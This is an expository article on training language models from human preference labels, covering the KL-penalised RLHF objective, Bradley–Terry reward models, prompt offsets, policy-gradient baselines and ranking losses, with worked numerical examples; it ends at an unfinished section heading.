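# Training Language Models from Human Preferences over Several Responses to the Same Prompt

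## What does a preference label over several responses record?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. The model generates two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person marks which is better. This judgment, called a preference label, ranks the responses wholly or in part. Developers use many thousands of these labels to make the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. They use RLHF when nobody can write a formula for a good result but most people recognise one when they see it, as with a clear summary or a helpful answer.

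### Prompts, responses and sampling

A prompt is the text given to the model, such as a question or an article to summarise. A response is one complete text that the model generates in reply, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) can therefore treat a language model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The prompt x is the situation, the response y is the action, and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy π generates y when given x.

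Since every draw is random, one prompt yields different responses. Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg to get a soft yolk?" and four samples from the same model come out as follows:

- **A:** "About six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water so the yolk stops cooking."
- **B:** "Six minutes."
- **C:** "It depends on the size of the egg and how soft you like the yolk."
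- **D:** "Twelve minutes."

A labeller ranks the responses A, B, C, D, from best to worst. A gives the time and a useful tip, B gives only the time, C is true but doesn't help someone cooking the egg, and D produces a hard yolk.

The temperature, T, controls how much the samples vary. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by T before converting the scores to probabilities, so a T below 1 favours the more likely tokens. If one token's raw score exceeds another's by 1, the first is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and 4.2 times as likely at T = 0.7, the setting Ziegler and colleagues used for continuing texts in a given style. At T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the model generates the same response every time and a labeller has nothing to compare.

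### From labels to a trained model

Later work treats as standard the recipe behind InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate good responses that labellers had written to about 13,000 prompts. They then sampled several responses to each of some 33,000 prompts and had labellers rank them. They used these rankings to train a reward model, a language model whose output layer is altered to give a single score to a prompt and response. The training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the difference between two scores determines the odds of preferring one response to the other.

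The last stage is reinforcement learning, for which Ouyang and colleagues needed another 31,000 prompts and no further labels. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a shorter route: it trains the policy on preferred and dispreferred responses without a separate reward model.)

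If the score were all that counted, training would push the policy towards whatever text the reward model happens to score highest, including text unlike anything the labellers ever saw. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

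Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, taken in the first term over prompts and the policy's responses to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

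For a single response, the reward after the penalty is r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Suppose the reference model generates response A to the egg question once in a hundred samples, and training has raised that to eight in a hundred. The ratio is 8, and its natural logarithm is 2.08. If A's score is 1.5, a β of 0.05 reduces the reward to 1.40, and a β of 0.5 reduces it to 0.46. If the trained model generates a response less often than the reference model does, the logarithm is negative, so the penalty term increases the reward.

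Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its responses close to the kind on which the reward model was accurate. Small changes in β can change the divergence a lot. In three of their runs against the same reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then to 0.05 raised the divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 and then to 19.0.

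In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic by holding the model close to the original. Their labels did not cover these qualities because they had asked people to judge style alone.

### Four formats for a label

Labellers can express a preference in several ways. The table applies four of them to the egg question.

| Format | Example of a label | What it settles | What it leaves open |
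|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | A over C | One pair | By how much A is better |
| Best of K (here K = 4) | A | A over B, A over C, A over D | The order of B, C and D |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | All six pairs | The size of each gap |
| Graded preference | A much better than D | One pair, with a rough strength | The quality of either response taken alone |

Labellers grade preferences on various scales. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers use a nine-point scale to mark how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Anthropic used the eight-point scale in its early work on Claude, but reduced each rating to a win or loss before training its reward model, so the model didn't receive the finer information.

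None of the four formats records how good any response is in absolute terms. If a labeller sees only C and D, C becomes the preferred response even though it doesn't help anyone boil an egg. Four excellent responses and four dreadful ones can both produce the ranking A, B, C, D. Lambert makes the same point about training data in general, that the preferred response is better than the alternatives shown but may well be wrong. The reward model's scores aren't absolute either. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise labels determine only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any prediction about which response a person will choose.

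A preference label also doesn't record the labeller's reasons. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on the output of many models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model's response was just "Jacob Zuma", who had left office. Another's named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second response. The label would be the same whether they chose it for the correct name, which seems the likeliest reason, or for its length or cautious tone.

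Instructions to labellers only partly narrow this down. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary, with faithfulness to the essence of the post first and similarity of style last, and told their labellers that there were no hard rules for trading them off. Each labeller weighed all six and gave one overall judgement.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

A labeller could instead give each response a mark out of ten. Marks would yield a ranking and also show whether even the best response was any good, but people do not give them consistently. Ziegler and colleagues report in a footnote that people in early experiments found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons proved "almost as useful" on synthetic tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had already found, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from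 Human Preferences*, that people judging clips of simulated robots gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

Both groups offer this as experience from collecting labels. Christiano and colleagues measured something slightly different. They replaced the human with a program with access to the true reward, which supplied either comparisons or exact totals. On simulated robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied widely in scale and were hard to fit. On Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards so that little more than the sign remained, neither kind of label was consistently better. Because a program labels consistently, the experiment cannot confirm that people are bad at scoring. It does suggest that little is lost by training on comparisons, even where perfect scores are available.

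Stiennon and colleagues trained on comparisons but still had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7. Summaries from their larger model trained on human feedback received the top overall score 45% of the time, against 23% for the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. A win rate could have shown that people preferred the model's summaries, but not how often they found nothing to improve in a summary.

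The other alternative to comparing responses is to have people write the ideal response themselves, as in supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues note that for many qualities, such as tone and harmlessness, judging two candidates is much easier than writing an ideal response. Many people who could not explain how to stop a yolk from setting can see that response A is more useful than response C.

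It also makes sense to show more than two responses, because the labeller only has to read the prompt once. Suppose a Reddit post takes a minute to read and each summary takes ten seconds. Reading the post and two summaries takes 80 seconds and yields one comparison. With four summaries, the reading takes 100 seconds. Choosing the best of the four yields three comparisons, while ranking them all yields six, at about 17 seconds per comparison. These figures leave out the time it takes to decide on the order, and the six comparisons from one ranking are not independent judgments. Ziegler and colleagues gave this saving as their reason for showing four options. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs from one reading of the prompt.

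### How the practice developed, and who labels now

The modern line of work starts with Christiano and colleagues, who showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 such queries, in under an hour. Their labellers could also call two clips equally good or decline to compare them. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a language model, GPT-2, and had labellers pick the best of four responses. For changing the style of a text, 5,000 labels were enough, while summarisation took 60,000. Stiennon and colleagues went back to pairs, worked more closely with their labellers, and released 64,832 comparisons of summaries. InstructGPT extended the method from single tasks to the varied requests that customers had sent OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors labelled the responses, and they preferred the output of a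 feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT at the end of 2022, it said it had used the same methods with small changes in how it collected the data.

In 2025 and 2026, other language models do much of the labelling instead of human contractors, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Its best-known early form is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model reads two responses along with a written principle and picks the one that fits the principle better. Price is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a model's label costs less than a cent. For some prompts, a program can label the responses, for instance by marking a correct solution to a mathematics problem as preferred and an incorrect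 one as dispreferred.

Developers still buy human labels from firms that organise professional labellers, on contracts that run for weeks and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some also collect labels from users by showing them two responses side by side in the product. NVIDIA has combined human labels with models' judgments. Lambert, who has trained open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, reports that academic studies find models' labels about as good as human ones for this kind of training, but that the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while models' labels are biased but not very noisy. This is a practitioner's judgment; the industry publishes little on the subject, and the proportions of human and machine labels behind the latest models are not public.

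## How does a pairwise label become a reward score?

A label on a pair records only which response won, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every response the policy might generate, including ones no labeller has seen. To turn labels into numbers, developers assume that each response has a hidden score and that the scores determine how likely each label is. They then adjust the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible.

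### From hidden scores to a probability

Suppose each response has a fixed score r, which a labeller perceives with some error ε. When comparing responses A and B, the labeller perceives their scores as r_A + ε_A and r_B + ε_B, and picks the response with the higher perceived score. If the errors favour B, the labeller can pick it even when r_B is lower than r_A.

How often that happens depends on the distribution of the errors. The Bradley–Terry model follows if they are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of an error below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Write Δ for r_A − r_B. If A's error is t, A wins whenever B's error is below t + Δ. Averaging the probability of this over all values of t, and substituting s = e^(−t), gives

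$$P(A\succ B)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-t}\,e^{-e^{-t}}\,e^{-e^{-(t+\Delta)}}\,dt=\int_0^{\infty}e^{-s(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,ds=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=\sigma(\Delta)$$

The function σ is the logistic function. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is σ(1) = 0.731. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.953. Each extra point in A's lead multiplies the odds that the labeller prefers A by e, about 2.72. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a gap of 1 corresponds to 174 Elo points.

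Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula by assuming that each person has a fixed bias for or against each response and would always choose the same way, so the randomness comes from which person does the labelling. They note that the same formula also follows if the randomness lies in the act of judging. A value of 0.731 could therefore mean that about 73 labellers in 100 always prefer A, or that any one labeller would pick A about 73 times in 100, and one label per pair is not enough to tell which.

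The Gumbel distribution is chosen partly for convenience. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone model instead. If the errors have the same spread in both models, a gap of 1 gives A a probability of 0.709 under Thurstone, close to Bradley–Terry's 0.731. The two models differ proportionally more on lopsided pairs. With a gap of 5, the worse response wins 0.7% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 0.3% under Thurstone.

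### The loss, and why surprising labels count for more

Training turns the formula round. The labels are known and the scores are not, so the developer looks for scores that make the labels probable. For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and dispreferred response y_l, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

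If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 when the labeler preferred A and −log 0.269 = 1.313 when the labeler preferred B.

The logarithm simplifies the algebra, but Lambert points out that maximizing the average log-probability of the labels is also a different problem from maximizing their average probability. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer A, and let p be the model's predicted probability for A. The average probability of a label is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so a model trained to maximize it would become certain of A even though 30% of labellers prefer the other response. The average log-probability is highest at p = 0.7, the actual share of labellers who prefer A.

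The gradient shows how much each label moves the scores. Writing Δ for the preferred response's score minus the other's,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r(x,y_w)}=-(1-\sigma(\Delta)),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r(x,y_l)}=1-\sigma(\Delta)$$

Gradient descent therefore pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down. The gradient has the same magnitude for both scores, 1 − σ(Δ), which is the probability the model gave to the opposite label.

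| Score gap Δ before the update | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

A label that contradicts a confident prediction has about twenty times as much effect on the reward scores as one that confirms it (0.953 against 0.047). This helps the model correct its mistakes, but it also means that a careless label distorts the scores more on an easy pair than on a close one.

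If labellers choose A 73.1% of the time, the pushes balance when the gap is exactly 1. Out of every 1,000 labels, the 731 for A each widen the gap with force 0.269, and the 269 for B each narrow it with force 0.731. If every labeller chooses A, all the pushes widen the gap. They weaken as it grows but never reach zero, so no finite gap minimizes the loss. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so nearly every pair counts as unanimous in the loss. According to Lambert, developers usually train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

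### The reward model

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarizes the text so far. Its output layer converts the hidden state into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, the developer replaces this layer with a much smaller one, the reward head, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to produce a single number.

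The head takes the hidden state at the last token as input, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that state can reflect the whole prompt and response. Liu and colleagues write the score as r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ is the hidden state and η is the list of weights. The head has one weight for each number in the hidden state, which is 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B, so it is a tiny part of the model.

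For each labelled pair, the same network scores the prompt with the preferred response and with the dispreferred one. If the developer trained only the head, this would be logistic regression on the difference between the two hidden states. Developers usually train the whole network, so the hidden state comes to represent whatever predicts people's choices. For InstructGPT, OpenAI built its reward model from a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, even though the largest policy had 175 billion. The smaller model saved computation, and training a reward model at the larger size was sometimes unstable.

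The method works because all responses share one network. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the public arena in which users compare chatbots. There, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average, so a separate score for each model is easy to estimate. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. If every response had its own separate score, its one label would push that score towards infinity or minus infinity and provide no information about new responses. With a shared network, a label on the egg question also changes the scores of other direct, practical answers.

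Sun and colleagues prove that this can work in principle for a simple network whose inputs are fixed summaries of each prompt and response. If the true scores vary smoothly with those summaries and few comparisons have a near-certain winner, the estimated score differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. Their bound applies to the average error over pairs like those in the data. When the two responses in each pair always answer the same prompt, the guarantee therefore doesn't cover score differences between responses to different prompts.

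### The prompt offset

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives A a score of 7 and B a score of 6. The gap is still 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is still 0.731 and the loss is still 0.313. The gradient is also the same, so training does not favour either set of scores.

The number added can also differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding a prompt offset c(x), which can be any function of the prompt alone, to the score r(x, y) doesn't change the Bradley–Terry probabilities for two responses to that prompt. A dataset with 30,000 prompts therefore leaves 30,000 offsets undetermined, however many labels each prompt has.

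Part of the offset often comes from a constant, called a bias, that the reward head adds after summing the weighted hidden state. The bias shifts both scores in a pair equally, so its gradient is zero and the labels never move it from its starting value. The rest of the offset comes from features of the hidden state that depend on the prompt and are the same for both responses.

The labels don't establish whether the responses to a prompt are any good, or whether scores on different prompts are comparable. If the best response to the egg question scores 2 and the best response to a request for a limerick scores 4, the limerick isn't necessarily better.

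Lambert describes a reward model's output as the relative likelihood that a labeller would choose the text. It is relative because the probability of choosing one response depends on the score of the other. Applying σ to A's score of 2 gives 0.881, the probability that A beats a response scoring 0, but no label determines what a response scoring 0 would look like.

A trained reward model's scores may still be meaningful across prompts. If rude responses lose comparisons on thousands of prompts, the network will probably learn to lower the score of any rude response, and four rude responses to a new prompt may all score low. But this is a side effect of using the same features for every prompt. The loss doesn't depend on whether scores are comparable across prompts, and accuracy on held-out pairs of responses to the same prompt can't show whether they are.

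Tasks with checkable answers can avoid the offset by using an outcome reward model, which Lambert also describes. This model learns from responses marked correct or incorrect one at a time and predicts the probability that an answer is correct. A prediction of 0.9 is meant to mean the same thing on every prompt. Some researchers have instead paired a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same problem and trained on the Bradley–Terry loss, which brings the offset back. This method also gets no pairs from problems that the model always or never solves.

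### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one important purpose the offset is harmless. For a single prompt, the training objective with its KL penalty is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total, Z(x), so that the results add up to 1:

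$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective makes the reference model drop out:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*. Zhao reaches the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.

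Suppose the reference model generates only A and B, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the scores are again 2 and 1. The best policy's odds of A over B are the reference odds, 0.25, multiplied by exp(1/β).

| β | Odds of A over B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 0.649 |
| 0.1 | 5,507 | 0.9998 |

At β = 1, the best policy still generates B more often than A because the reference model generates B so much more often. At β = 0.1, the best policy almost never generates B, even though the reward model predicts that 27% of labels would favour B.

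Adding c(x) to every score multiplies each term exp(r/β) by exp(c(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the factors cancel. The table would be the same with scores of 7 and 6. This cancellation also allows direct preference optimization to work without a reward model.

The calculation is idealized because there are far too many possible responses to compute Z(x), so a training algorithm has to approach π* by sampling. The formula is still useful because it shows that a reward model has to get the sizes of the gaps between responses' scores right, as well as their order.

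Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. They trained ordinary classifiers to predict, for each response separately, whether it had won its comparison, and used the log-odds of winning as the score. In their experiments, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. They tested both kinds of model by using them to pick the best of 500 responses to each prompt, which depends only on the order of the scores. Under a KL penalty, the gaps between scores also matter, and doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β. In the example, doubling them would raise the probability of A from 0.405 to 0.649.

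### Where the offset still matters

A constant added to all the scores matters again when the policy is trained on sampled responses. The simplest algorithm draws a response from the policy and changes the parameters in the direction that makes the response more probable, by an amount proportional to its score. The constant therefore changes the update from any single sample. On average it has no effect, because it pushes every response's probability up and those probabilities must still add up to 1.

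If a policy generates A and B equally often and its only parameter is the log-odds of A, increasing that parameter raises log π(A) at a rate of 0.5 and lowers log π(B) at the same rate. Without the KL penalty, the gradient estimate from one sample is the reward score multiplied by 0.5 if the sample is A, or by −0.5 if it is B.

| Scores of A and B | Estimate if A is drawn | Estimate if B is drawn | Average | Standard deviation |
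|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 and 6 | 3.5 | −3.0 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The average gradient estimate is the same in each row, so with unlimited samples all three sets of scores would lead to the same policy. With an offset of 5, however, the algorithm needs about 19 times as many samples to estimate the gradient as precisely as in the first row. In the last row, subtracting the average score of 1.5 removes the noise. Real policies choose among far more responses and some noise always remains, but subtracting a good estimate of the average score, known as a baseline, still reduces it.

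Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a learned value function, a second network that predicts the remaining reward from the prompt and the response so far. If every prompt's scores have their own arbitrary offset, the value function has to learn all of the offsets, and until it does, its errors affect the policy's updates. If it starts near 0 when the scores average 5, PPO will at first treat almost every response as better than expected and make it more probable. OpenAI initialized InstructGPT's value function with the reward model's weights, which should have given it some information about the offsets from the start.

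OpenAI also normalized the scores before reinforcement learning, shifting them all by one constant so that responses written by labellers scored 0 on average. This sets the overall level but doesn't remove differences between prompts. If the labeller's response scores 8 on one prompt and 2 on another, subtracting the average of 5 leaves them at 3 and −3. A score of 1 is then below the labeller's response on the first prompt and well above it on the second.

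Other algorithms remove the prompt offset directly by sampling a group of responses to each prompt and comparing them with one another. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) takes each response's score and subtracts the mean score of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean of the whole group and, in its original form, divides by the group's standard deviation. The results, called advantages, take the place of the raw scores in the update. For four responses to the egg question they might be as follows:

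| Response | Score | Score with offset of 5 | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 2.67 | 1.07 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 1.33 | 0.53 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −3 | 2 | −4 | −1.60 |

Both score columns give the same advantages because the offset shifts the mean as much as it shifts each score. Neither method needs a value function, but both give the best of the four responses a positive advantage even when all four are bad. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the overall size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.03 would produce practically the same GRPO advantages as those in the table, even though such small differences may just be reward model error.

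The offset does most harm when a developer filters responses by absolute score. If the developer kept every response scoring above 1.5 for further fine-tuning, the scores in the first column would let through only A, while those in the second would let through all four responses, including the one that recommends twelve minutes for a soft yolk. Picking the best response within each prompt avoids the problem. So does comparing two policies' average scores on the same prompts, because the offsets cancel. Comparing averages from different sets of prompts can mislead.

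### Comparing responses to different prompts

Labels could determine the offsets if some of them compared responses to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't require the two responses to share a prompt, and Sun and colleagues argue that the usual restriction to one prompt has no theoretical advantage. Their argument is based more on label quality than on the offsets. People make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, as responses from the same model to one prompt often are. Responses to different prompts tend to be further apart because the model handles some prompts better than others.

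They model this with normally distributed scores and a labeller who picks the better response with probability σ(bΔ), where Δ is the gap between the two scores and b is the labeller's skill. They report that as b² times the variance of the scores goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 10, the share of correct labels rises from 67.5% to 72.5%, 77.8% and 84.3%. (The percentages match their formula if the variance is that of the gap between two scores, which is twice that of a single score. The trend is the same either way.) If average scores vary as much from prompt to prompt as scores do within a prompt, drawing pairs across prompts doubles the variance, which would raise the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5% when b² times the variance starts at 1.

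The experiments used three open models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B) and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, each with about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts. A simulated labeller, rather than people, labelled the responses. It used true scores from an existing reward model, called the golden reward model, and made mistakes according to the formula above, with b set to 1 in the main runs. The reward models under test were small networks and decision-tree classifiers that took Gemma 2B's fixed summaries of the text as input. Each trained on 40,000 labelled pairs, drawn either within prompts or across them, and then selected the response it scored highest out of 500 for each test prompt.

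In the main runs, the reward models trained across prompts picked responses that the golden reward model scored higher. Sun and colleagues call the gains substantial but show their size only in charts. The models were tested on choosing among responses to one prompt, where offsets don't affect the choice, so the benefit must have come from better or more informative labels.

Two further experiments support that explanation. In the first, Sun and colleagues had the golden model rank ten responses to each prompt and kept the middle two, so the responses in each pair were very similar. Training on pairs from the same prompt then often failed to produce a useful reward model, and training on pairs from different prompts helped a great deal. In the second, they kept the best and worst of the ten. Cross-prompt pairs then had a smaller advantage but did no evident harm. Randomly sampled pairs had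 average score gaps close to those of the very similar pairs, so ordinary sampling in these datasets was closer to the case where cross-prompt labels help most.

It is uncertain how far this result applies to people, because the simulation leaves out the main difficulty of comparing responses to different prompts. The simulated labeller's accuracy depends only on the score gap, whether or not the prompts match. A person asked whether a good answer about eggs is better than a mediocre limerick must first decide what "better" means, and different people may choose different standards. Also, if the golden model was trained on comparisons within prompts, as most reward models are, then how its scores compare across prompts depends partly on arbitrary offsets for each prompt.

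Cross-prompt labels would also take longer to collect. In the earlier example of Reddit summaries, comparing summaries of two different posts would take 140 seconds of reading instead of 80. In the time needed to read 40,000 ordinary pairs, labelers could read about 23,000 cross-prompt pairs. The main experiment, however, gave both methods the same number of labels.

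## How are rankings of three or more responses used?

The Bradley–Terry loss needs one preferred and one dispreferred response, but a labeller who has read four responses can give more information. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers only for the best of the four and trained on that choice directly. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents two options for when labellers rank all the responses. The developer can either compute the probability of the whole ranking under the Plackett–Luce model or split the ranking into pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair.

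To see how these losses differ, suppose the labeller ranks the egg responses A, B, C, D, and the reward model currently scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1.

### The best of four

If b is the response that the labeller picks, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}}=-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Ziegler and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign. The fraction is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Here the exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 11.475. The model therefore gives the choice of A a probability of 7.389/11.475 = 0.644, and the loss is 0.440.

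The softmax, like the Bradley–Terry model, follows from assuming independent Gumbel errors. With two responses, it reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their scores, and each further response adds one term to the denominator. The loss does not depend on how the labeller would order B, C and D.

### The Plackett–Luce model

A full ranking can be treated as a series of best-of-K choices. The labeller picks the best of the four responses, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. The Plackett–Luce model multiplies the softmax probabilities of these choices. With the responses numbered from best to worst,

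$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

| Responses left | Choice | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | 0.644 | 0.440 |
| B, C, D | B | 0.665 | 0.408 |
| C, D | C | 0.731 | 0.313 |

The probability of the ranking is the product, 0.313, and its loss is the sum, 1.161. (That the last choice also has a loss of 0.313 is a coincidence.)

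*Modelling rankings in R* (2018) traces the model to an axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available. In the example, the odds of A over B are 2.72 when the labeller sees only those two responses, and still 2.72 (0.644/0.237) when the labeller also sees C and D. Near-duplicate responses are the usual counterexample to the axiom.

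The model also assumes that every choice depends on the same scores and has the same amount of noise. This assumption fails when a labeller thinks hard about the best response and then orders the rest carelessly.

Adding 5 to all four scores multiplies the top and bottom of every fraction by e⁵, which leaves the fractions unchanged. A ranking therefore provides no more information about the prompt offset than a pair does.

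The same likelihood can train a policy without a reward model, as in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends DPO to rankings.

### Splitting the ranking into pairs

A ranking of K responses implies K(K−1)/2 pairwise results. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues applied the Bradley–Terry loss to all of them and took the mean:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}}=-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)$$

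| Pairs | Score gap | Loss per pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over D | 1 | 0.313 | 0.940 |
| A over C, B over D | 2 | 0.127 | 0.254 |
| A over D | 3 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

The six losses add up to 1.242, and their mean is 0.207. Taking the mean matters because the rankings varied in length. If the losses were only summed, a prompt with nine responses (36 pairs) would count about six times as much as a prompt with four.

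### Why the losses can't be compared

These losses can't be compared directly because a best-of-four label is one of 4 possible outcomes, a full ranking is one of 24, and a pairwise label is one of 2. A model that gave all four responses the same score would have a best-of-four loss of 1.386, a Plackett–Luce loss of 3.178 and a mean pairwise loss of 0.693. The lowest of the losses, 0.207, therefore doesn't show that pair splitting fits the label best. A developer has to compare the trained reward models on the same held-out labels.

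Converting the summed pairwise loss of 1.242 back to a probability gives 0.289, the probability that six independent comparisons would all agree with the ranking. The summed loss is not the negative logarithm of a ranking's probability, because independent comparisons can give circular outcomes, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a labeller who ranks the responses can't produce. Of the 64 possible outcomes, 40 are circular, and with these scores their combined probability is 28%.

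The gradients show how the losses differ in training. The table gives the push on each score, positive for up.

| Response | Best of four | Plackett–Luce | Six pairs, summed | Six pairs, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.356 | +0.356 | +0.436 | +0.073 |
| B | −0.237 | +0.098 | +0.119 | +0.020 |
| C | −0.087 | −0.063 | −0.119 | −0.020 |
| D | −0.032 | −0.391 | −0.436 | −0.073 |

The best-of-four loss lowers B's score more than D's, even though the labeller would have ranked B second. This happens because the label records only that A was chosen, and B has the highest score among the other responses. The two losses that use the full ranking raise B's score and lower D's.

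With pair splitting, the push on a response is the number of pairs it won minus the number the model predicted it would win. A won three and the model predicted 2.564, so the push on A is 0.436. Averaging over the six pairs divides every push by six without changing its direction, so when all rankings have the same length, it has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Unlike pair splitting, Plackett–Luce doesn't treat the top and bottom of a ranking symmetrically. The labeller chooses A first and sets it aside, so A takes part in only one choice, while D is passed over in all three.

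### Six pairs are not six observations

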